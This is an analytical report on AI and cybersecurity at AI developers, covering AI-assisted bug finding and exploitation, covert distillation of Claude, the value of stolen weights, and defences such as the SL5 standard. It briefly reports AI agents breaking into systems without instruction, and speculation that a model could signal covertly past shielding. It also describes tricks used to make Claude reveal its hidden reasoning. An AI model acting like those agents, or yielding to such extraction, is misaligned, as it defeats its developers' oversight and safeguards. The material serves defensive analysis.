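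Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had both advantages, although attackers can also read its code because it is public. Its engineers built a system that assigns a model to one part of the code, tells it that the part contains a bug, and asks it for a test case that triggers the bug. Other parts of the system discard duplicate reports and send the remaining ones to engineers. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423 bugs, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. One bug that Mozilla published from this work had been in the code for 20 years.

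Older defences also worked. Mozilla had once changed the browser's design to rule out a whole type of attack instead of fixing each instance, and its logs showed the models repeatedly trying that type of attack and failing. This is the best evidence here that good design can withstand a much more skilled attacker.

If software contains a limited number of exploitable bugs, defenders can eventually fix most of them, leaving few for attackers to find. Mozilla's experience partly supports this. Brian Grinstead, one of its senior engineers, reported in November that each round of work with newer Claude models had "left fewer, subtler bugs to find". But Grinstead added that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Firefox evidently still had many bugs that the previous model couldn't find, and an attacker with the newer model could have looked for them too.

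Much therefore depends on how long defenders have the better model to themselves, which is months at most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4–7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027. The lead among closed models can be even shorter. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), although the stronger version of Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead.

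### The attacker's case

Fixing a flaw also tells attackers where it was. Once a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can:

1. compare the old version with the new one to see which lines changed;
2. work out what was wrong with the old lines;
3. write an exploit for them;
4. search the internet for machines that still run the old version.

The second and third steps used to take an expert days or weeks. AI models, and not only the best ones, can now do much of that work. On 31 August 2026, one person used a cheap open-weight model to run a few hundred AI agents against PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing. Its maker had disclosed two flaws four days earlier. Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* how the agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations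 in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. Early access to a better model would have helped the victims only if it had helped them install the fix.

Attackers sometimes start before a fix is available. In October a researcher using AI took a week to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the official patch, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Ezra and Zhang say the attempts began only 12 hours before the fix. Both could be right if the corrected code was public well before the official release.

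Defenders also have to protect everything, whereas an attacker can pick the weakest point. A company that patches 99 percent of its 5,000 machines on time still has 50 that an attacker could use. This matters less in systems with several layers of defense, where one weak point is usually not enough. According to Mozilla, one serious bug in Firefox usually gets an attacker only into a sealed-off part of the browser, and getting further takes more bugs.

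*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An obvious reason is that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another, but a defender whose agent does the same may have shut down a hospital.

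### From disclosure to exploit, and to patch

Measurements of how long vulnerabilities take to exploit and to patch depend heavily on what the researchers count. On exploitation, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives figures from the security firm Rapid7, and Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* covers a website called the Zero Day Clock. On patching, Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) gives figures from the security firm Synack, and Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) gives figures from the rating agency Moody's.

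| What was measured | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication until US officials list the flaw as exploited, median | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Time to exploit, average | 63 days (2018) | Under 7 days (2025) | The Costa Rica News |
| Time to exploit, average | Nearly a year (2021) | About a day (2026) | Tom's Hardware |
| Time to patch, median | 32 days | 43 days (2025) | The Costa Rica News |
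| Time to patch, average, Synack's customers | 63 days (2024) | 38 days (2025) | Help Net Security |
| Time to patch flaws that attackers already exploit, median | – | 87 days (2026) | Poireault |

The Zero Day Clock's fall from a year to a day probably overstates the real change. It counts only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so the most recent years are missing the slow cases, such as a flaw disclosed this autumn that attackers first use next summer. Still, all three measures of exploitation moved in the same direction. The patching figures conflict, perhaps because companies that pay for regular security testing are also quicker to fix what it finds.

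An organisation that installs patches after 43 days is safe from an attacker who needs 63 days to write an exploit. It is exposed for 36 days if the attacker needs seven days, and for nearly 43 if the attacker needs an hour. Most of the damage from faster exploits has therefore already happened, and going from seven days to an hour would add only one more week of exposure. The organisation would gain far more by patching faster. The NCSC now advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours, which most organisations are far from doing.

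Attackers could still gain a lot by exploiting more flaws. Publishers recorded 48,244 new vulnerabilities in 2025, and Rapid7 confirmed that attackers had exploited 146 of the serious ones, up from 71 the year before. Many of the others would be useless to an attacker, but some were probably safe only because nobody thought exploiting them was worth an expert's time, and AI lowers the cost of that work.

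Through the summer of 2026, the evidence looked better for defenders than many people had feared. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and Martin noted in September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Then the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is only one month of data, and victims may have become more likely to notice or report that an attacker used AI. But if criminals were waiting for cheap models to gain the new capabilities, we would expect a delay before attacks rose.

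AI therefore seems to help defenders most with software that its owner can scan and fix quickly, and attackers most with everything that stays unpatched for weeks. The slowly patched group will probably remain much larger for the next year or two.

### An AI developer's position

An AI developer is unusually well placed to use AI for defence. It has its best model before anyone else, can run it without the safeguards that limit customers, and has the computing power to scan all its code repeatedly. On a smaller scale, AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform, and in two weeks it found and fixed several real problems.

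However, much of an AI developer's code is new. Firefox has had decades of outside scrutiny, while training code changes every day, often because an AI agent has rewritten it, and each change can introduce a flaw after the last scan. Mozilla plans to have models check every change as it arrives. An AI developer could do the same, but people would still have to fix the flaws the models found. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and an AI developer that asked as many of its engineers to fix bugs would have to slow down its research.

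Flaws in suppliers' software are harder for a developer to fix. It can't repair a cloud provider's or chip maker's software, and may not be able to read the code. It can scan open-source packages, but it still depends on strangers to release safe versions. Installing every update within hours is also risky because an update may be poisoned, as the LiteLLM attack showed. Since waiting leaves known flaws unpatched, the developer needs some way to test updates before installing them, and AI could speed up that testing.

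Hardware takes the longest to fix. Updating the built-in software on thousands of AI chips may mean stopping a training run, and a flaw in a chip's design may remain until the company replaces the chip. An attacker who finds such a flaw could have months to use it. If AI models become as good at finding flaws in chips as they are at finding them in browsers, hardware flaws could become an AI developer's most serious weakness.

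AI hacking skills change the threat from criminals more than the threat from the strongest states. RAND already rated those states as very likely to succeed with zero-days, so AI has little room to improve their chances. The NCSC similarly thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A company that worried only about spies stealing its model weights should now also worry about criminal gangs, which might sell them. A developer's own agents gain the same skills, and such agents have broken into systems without being told to.

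### Attacks that AI changes little

Hacking skills don't help an attacker bribe an employee or plug in a recorder behind a television. A model can look for staff with money problems and write a persuasive first message, but it can't make the employee accept the bribe. To plant the recorder, someone has to enter the building and risk arrest.

AI gives neither attackers nor defenders a clear advantage when it comes to stolen passwords. Of the break-ins that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, 44 percent began with a valid account that lacked a second login check, and 25 percent with an exploited vulnerability. AI makes it easier to trick people into giving up passwords, but physical security keys stop most of these tricks even when the messages are well written.

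If developers use AI to fix most of the vulnerabilities in their software, attackers will have more reason to target the developers' employees. A state will probably bribe an employee if that is cheaper than a chain of new exploits. Better software security could therefore make insiders a larger share of the remaining risk, even if no more of them become dishonest.

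## How much would a thief gain?

Breaking into an AI developer or bribing an employee is expensive and risky, so a rival would do it only for something it couldn't get by cheaper means. The gain from theft is only what it adds to what those means provide. Several Chinese companies apparently already get a lot from American models through ordinary accounts, by asking them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. A company can also wait a few months until anyone can download a model of similar ability.

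A rival that wants to sell AI would probably gain much less than the stolen model cost to train, though it could still gain a lot if the model speeds up its research. Someone who only wants to do harm may need just a few dozen chips to use the model.

| Route | What the taker gets | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The whole model, without the safeguards on the developer's servers | Chips, and the know-how to build the next model | Until similar models are freely available, probably months | The developer may never notice |
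| Learning methods | A way to improve every model it trains | Chips, data and engineers | Until others discover the methods or find better ones | Hardly at all |
| Distillation | A partial copy of the skills it asks about | The model's full ability; it also needs its own base model and chips | Until the next model comes out, when it has to start again | The developer receives every question, but among billions of others |

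Stealing a model's weights adds least when the model is already on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers and also used Claude to help build its training environments and study new model designs. A company with enough fake accounts can therefore use the model as a research assistant without stealing it, although the developer can cut off access. A thief would gain more from an unreleased model because rivals can't query it at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and finished training between July and October 2026.

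Anthropic's behaviour suggests that its methods are valuable too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the information is also commercially sensitive, so safety isn't the only motive. But if a few paragraphs could speed up a rival, a thief could gain from learning what any reader of the full version knows.

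### How distillation works

Anthropic describes covert distillation, with Claude as the "teacher" and another lab's model as the "student", in its September report and in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It usually goes like this:

1. Get access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a lab there uses a proxy service, which opens accounts with false identities, stolen bank cards or stolen keys. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the lab's questions with those of ordinary customers.
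2. Ask questions. The lab sends huge numbers of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, such as coding and the use of tools.
3. Save the answers, and if possible the reasoning that led to them. A full solution teaches the student more than a bare result.
4. Clean the data. The lab throws out bad examples and puts the rest into a standard form. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, had Claude do some of this.
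5. Train the student on the cleaned data, so that it becomes more likely to answer the same tasks as the teacher did.

The teacher can also grade answers, as Claude did for DeepSeek using a rubric. A lab can use such grades to train the student by reinforcement learning, instead of training it to copy the teacher.

Anthropic tries hardest to stop step 3. Developers who build on Claude receive its reasoning only in encrypted form and send it back with their next message, so Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found ways to make Claude print the hidden text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to write it out. Another distiller asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign from the few that worked.

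Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a student's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. The student can also become better at dangerous tasks that hardly appear in the exchanges, and it doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. But the copy is incomplete, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models at hacking.

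### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised the industry (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others were using "obfuscated" methods to "free-ride" on its investments (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude*, 2026). Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. The first three rows below are from its February disclosure, and the others are from its September report.

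| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | See above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
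| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |

SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. These overlap with the 151 million, so the two figures shouldn't be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at over three times the earlier daily rate. Either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic got better at spotting its accounts.

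All of these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to each company. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the accusations support its long-standing argument for restricting chip exports to China. As partial corroboration, Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, and the FBI, NSA and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in their September warning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Large campaigns probably took place, but their exact size is much less certain.

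The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much training data a company obtained. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, but how many is unclear. The requests DeepSeek forwarded also exposed secrets, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

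The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He also pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. According to Heffernan, China's embassy said that accusations against Moonshot, over both distillation and the use of restricted chips, were entirely unfounded.

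### Defences in Claude Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it extended preserved thinking to every developer account that uses the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude's servers now check whether encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed before Claude answers. Only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so distillers can't simply move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban.

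This also burdens honest developers. Many shorten old messages in a long conversation to save money, or change the available tools partway through, and they may have to rewrite their software. On Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, the main check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August, so distillers still have a reason to steal keys to older accounts.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has reported that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. A 99 percent cut would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, while a 90 percent cut would leave about 15 million. The larger figure is nearly the total for all three February campaigns, and is perhaps enough to be useful.

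Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from an earlier Fable model, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A developer that protects only its newest model may just push distillers towards its previous model.

As another precaution during training, Anthropic kept certain AI research skills in Fable 5.2, such as writing fast code for AI chips and improving model designs, roughly at the level of Opus 5.5. This limit is in the weights, so it would also affect a thief, at least until they trained the model further.

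### Rivals are close behind, and chips are scarce

The main objection to ranking theft first is that a stolen model soon loses its value. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months. For AI in general, Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the current gap at 6.5 months. On these figures, a rival that stole today's best released model would gain about half a year.

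The same institute calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power for training would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, according to Heffernan. If that is right, stopping distillation would make a developer's weights about twice as valuable to a thief. But computing power only partly explains gaps between models, and Chinese labs' own ideas may account for some of the months that the institute credits to distillation.

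The second part of the objection is about chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's main AI data centre has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

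Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use imported and smuggled ones and rent others abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the Institute for Progress's estimate for the whole country, including all of these, as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s now and 8.8 million in 2027. The Horinger site is less than 2 percent of the current total.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that fills two terabytes needs at least 25 of them, and perhaps 50 in practice. A data centre with 81,000 H100s could hold more than 1,500 copies, each handling many requests at once. That would be plenty for a research department or an intelligence agency, though it might not be enough to serve the whole world. The shortage of chips would therefore limit a thief's ability to sell the model or train a better one more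 than their ability to use it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The amount of progress made in six months can vary widely. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

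Suppose one developer is six calendar months ahead of another. We can measure the lead in "ordinary months", meaning months of progress at the old speed:

lead in ordinary months = lead in calendar months × speed of research

Faster research makes theft more valuable mainly when the thief's own research hasn't sped up too. If the developer works at twice the normal speed, a six-month lead contains 12 months of progress at normal speed (7.8 to 18 months over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times normal speed). A thief still working at normal speed would need a year to make the progress in that doubled-speed lead, so theft saves it a year instead of six months. If the thief's research has also doubled in speed, it could catch up in six months, so theft saves no more time than before.

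By the same arithmetic, open-weight models could be falling further behind in ability even as their lag in calendar time shrinks. Using the midpoints of AISI's ranges, the lag was 8 months for most of 2025 and is now 5.5 months. But if the leading developers now work twice as fast, those 5.5 months contain 11 months of progress at the ordinary pace. This is only an illustration, because it combines a measure of hacking ability with an estimate for one company.

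A stolen model might also speed up the thief's later research, as Aschenbrenner feared. If 80 percent of Anthropic's extra speed comes from AI, a thief with the same internal models might work at up to 1.8 times its old speed. In a year, it would then make progress that used to take almost 22 months, on top of what it gained from the theft. This is close to a best case for the thief, because its researchers also need chips for experiments and have to learn to use the model well. METR found that people at Anthropic still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

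The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. At 1.4, the six-month lead is equivalent to 8.4 ordinary months rather than 12. The benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on harder research problems may be slower.

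The lag between released models may understate how much a thief would gain. Someone who stole an unreleased model would also gain the months until its release. So the case for guarding weights is strongest for unreleased models that are good at AI research.

### A thief who wants to do harm

The shortage of chips is much less of an obstacle to a thief who wants to hack, spy or build weapons. They don't have to serve customers or train a successor, and a few copies of the model may be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network for $168 a run.

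The criminals in Anthropic's September report did a lot of damage without stealing a model or owning a data centre. They used Claude through accounts and stolen keys, so their work ran on computers that any paying customer could rent. One group, which Anthropic links to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, went from a single stolen password token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another operator in the same network collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

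This evidence shows that serious harm takes little computing power, but also that criminals can do it without stealing weights. A stolen model would add freedom from bans and filters, along with skills that open models don't have yet. Even a few months of these advantages could help an attacker a lot, because many organisations take more than a month to install a patch. A state able to steal frontier weights could easily get 50 chips.

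### What would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is a measure of how well outsiders can run and improve a frontier model without its makers' help. A developer could test this by giving a separate team the weights of a recent model and a fixed number of chips, but no documentation and no contact with the people who built it. After a month, the developer could compare the team's speed, cost and results with its own. A longer trial could measure whether the team improved the model and whether the model sped up the team's own research. The objection would be mostly right if the team needed half a year to get the model working properly, but if it needed only a week, stolen weights would be worth nearly as much as the developer's own copy.

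The test would cost less with open-weight models, since many companies already run and retrain models they didn't build. But these models usually come with instructions and supporting software, so the results would make a thief's job look easier than it is.

For distillation, researchers could train identical student models on different amounts of a teacher's output and measure how quickly the benefit levels off. That would show whether cutting a distiller's data by 90 percent does much to reduce what it gains. Estimates like METR's for other developers, especially those that are behind, would also help. If those developers are speeding up as much as Anthropic, stealing a model with a six-month lead still saves a thief only six months.

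## Which defences to build first

A developer has to spend its security budget before anyone knows how much a thief would gain or how often its own agents will misbehave. Knowing which threat is worst would not be enough to decide what to build first, because some defences work against several threats and others take years to build.

### Four tests

Work on a defence that takes years to build has to start long before the defence is needed. If a company wants a shielded data centre by January 2029 and construction takes three years, work had to begin in January 2026, even if weak passwords were a bigger problem at the time. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They drew on a workshop of 20 experts and based their deadlines on AI capabilities rather than dates.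 For example, a developer should be able to detect agents seriously misusing its computing power by the time those agents do most of its research. A developer has reached that point if giving up the agents would set it back more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

Which defences to build first also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A company can't take back stolen weights or ideas, but it can sometimes reverse tampering. An engineer can restore an altered weights file from a clean copy, though removing a backdoor caused by poisoned data may require retraining the model.

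A defence that works against several threats is valuable because nobody knows the right ranking of threats. A measure that works against theft, hijacking, tampering and rogue agents is still useful if the developer has misjudged which is worst.

Finally, security slows research, mostly because researchers spend time waiting for approval, asking colleagues for results they are not allowed to see, or working without tools they are used to.

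Build time determines when to start work on a defence, and the other three factors determine whether it is worth having, so adding all four into a single score would be a mistake.

### Seven measures

The table applies the tests to seven measures. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence so far, and any of them could be different for a particular company's systems.

| Measure | Theft | Hijacking | Tampering | Own agents | Time to build | Cost to research |
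|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for people and agents | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weeks to months | Low |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Strong for weights, weak for ideas | Some | Little | Some | Months | Grows with use of agents |
| Review of changes by a second party | Little | Some | Strong | Strong | Weeks | Moderate |
| Separation of research groups | Strong for ideas | Some | Some | Some | Months | High |
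| Records of where data and code came from | Little | Some | Strong | Some | Months | Low |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted | Strong for weights | Little | Some | Some | Years | Low once it exists |
| Isolated facilities | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Years | Very high |

Narrow permissions are the best defence to build first, as the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that the researchers found a bug in how Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum, handled image files. The bug got them into the forum's server, where they found users' sign-in tokens, the strings of characters that prove someone has logged in. Some of these tokens belonged to OpenAI staff and also worked on ChatGPT, which gave the researchers a way into the company's private code. If the tokens had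 worked only on the forum, the bug would have been a minor problem. OpenAI has since narrowed what the tokens can do.

Narrow permissions, which Rescorla calls current best practice, also limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do. The company doesn't have to predict whether the cause will be a stranger's email, a poisoned training set or the agent's own bad judgement.

Requiring a second reviewer to approve changes protects against tampering, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading files. The Hacktron researchers could read files in OpenAI's repository, but to alter one they had to submit a suggested change, which OpenAI did not accept. For the most sensitive operations, a company can enforce review by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can act alone. But people approve requests out of habit and AI auditors miss some sabotage, so review works best when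 it is limited to a few important changes a day.

Limits on outgoing traffic become more awkward as AI does more of the work. Suppose a company wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least a year, even if the thief uses the whole connection the entire time:

2 trillion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token, that limit allows roughly 16,000 tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, about 320 agents can send out everything they write. A company with thousands of agents would have to raise the limit, compress the text, or send out only results. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. That greatly reduces traffic, but it also hides the reasoning from any monitor outside the area.

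Separating research groups is the main way to protect ideas, and the burden depends on how strictly a company separates them. An informal need-to-know rule adds little burden, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A company could reserve formal compartments for the few projects that a rival would most want.

Records of where data and code came from make it possible to repair the damage from an attack, though they can't stop one. If someone discovers poisoned data, a company that knows which documents went into which model can find the affected models. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to record which version of a screening program checked each batch of data, so that they can recheck old batches when screening improves.

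Hardware encryption is meant to keep weights safe even after an intruder has taken over the computer that holds the AI chip. It works like this:

1. The data reaches the chip in encrypted form.
2. The chip shuts the host computer out of the part of its memory it is about to use.
3. The chip decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. The chip encrypts the result, and only then lets the host back in.

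Current chips do part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor as well as on the AI chip, and commercial makers don't claim to resist attackers with physical access. The chip also has to run only approved code, since an intruder could otherwise make it output the weights. Even approved operations may leak data when someone combines them in an unexpected order, and nobody has a proven way to prevent this in large training runs.

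### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working out how a developer could reach RAND's top security level. Its technical side includes about 100 engineers and other specialists. It published the first draft of a standard, version 0.1, in spring 2026. Security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

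The draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can afford to keep that model off the internet and sell access to a weaker one. This partly answers RAND's objection that a commercial model has to be online.

The result is a network within a network. The outer part, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the outside world, although it can join several buildings through encrypted links. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the most capable models. Each enclave sits in one building and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it.

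Suppose a model doing research in an enclave has a new training method to test. It writes the code and sends it to the outer network, where a confined machine runs the experiment without access to the model's weights. The model can try out code quickly this way, but inside the enclave every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. An engineer trying to find out why a training run has gone wrong can't just log in and experiment.

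The rooms would have no windows unless fire rules require them, and no phones or wireless devices. At least two people with the highest of five levels of internal clearance would have to be present, and anyone with a lower clearance would need an escort. Metal shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could otherwise read from outside. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary those signals to communicate secretly, though they cite no case of this.

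The draft covers only the defences that a company has to start working on years ahead, and assumes that most ordinary security is already in place. The table lists the main items.

| Requirement | Why it can't wait | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Makers have to include them before the design goes to the factory | Chips that meet the requirements, and certainty that they will exist in time |
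| Shielded buildings | Construction and inspection take years | Agreement on how much shielding is enough, and on whether a company can certify itself |
| Vetted staff | Checks and interviews take time, and someone has to repeat them | Access to government records; privacy laws in some states may also limit monitoring |
| Screening of outside data | It depends on new research | A method that works against skilled attackers |
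| Secure links between sites | They determine where a company can train its models | Certainty that any long-distance link is safe from a state |

The defence in the last row could be expensive. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, and anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This is a problem for companies that train one model across several data centres, because those sites constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites by hand once a day, but they call this idea speculative.

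The architecture is strongest against the theft of weights and weakest against tampering. A cap on outgoing data doesn't restrict what comes in, and models need a great deal of outside text for training. The draft requires companies to hold that text in a separate area and screen it, but according to the draft, even the best available screening is not good enough. Isolation and signed code would obstruct the developer's own agents if they went rogue, as well as spies, but this draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

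The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that, without a change of course, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. OpenAI has predicted automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the most valuable models will for a time run in facilities that can't protect them from the strongest states.

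### Breaches that needed no such skill

The publicly known breaches of AI developers in 2025 and 2026 mostly began with a supplier, a software package or a badly set permission, and none required the attacker to defeat a shielded room. The companies could have prevented most of them with controls they already knew about.

OpenAI had at least two incidents involving suppliers or packages before the Hacktron break-in. In November 2025, hackers stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they got the names, email addresses and locations of some OpenAI customers, but not their payment details or prompts. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

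The second case shows that a company can understand a problem and still fix it too slowly. SecurityWeek reports that at the end of March 2026, attackers tampered with the software package Axios and exposed material that OpenAI used to sign its Mac programs. OpenAI responded with a rule that its computers would refuse new versions of packages until they had been public for a while. This defence causes little disruption because the wait can be short. People often discover malicious versions within hours, as happened with LiteLLM.

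OpenAI introduced the rule in stages. In May, attackers poisoned another set of packages, called TanStack, and infected two employees' devices that still had the old settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories the two employees could open. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove a program comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign of misuse, but it replaced the certificates, and Mac users had about a month to update their software. OpenAI could undo this damage, which it couldn't have done if the attackers had taken a research method.

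Hackers used the LiteLLM compromise to breach Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that in April a worker at an Anthropic contractor combined their own access with details from the Mercor leak about how Anthropic named its models, and that the worker's group used these to guess where to find Mythos and began using it. This may be the same episode as the contractors' use of Mythos Preview without filters, although published accounts of how they got in differ. Either way, knowing a web address should not have been enough to reach a restricted model.

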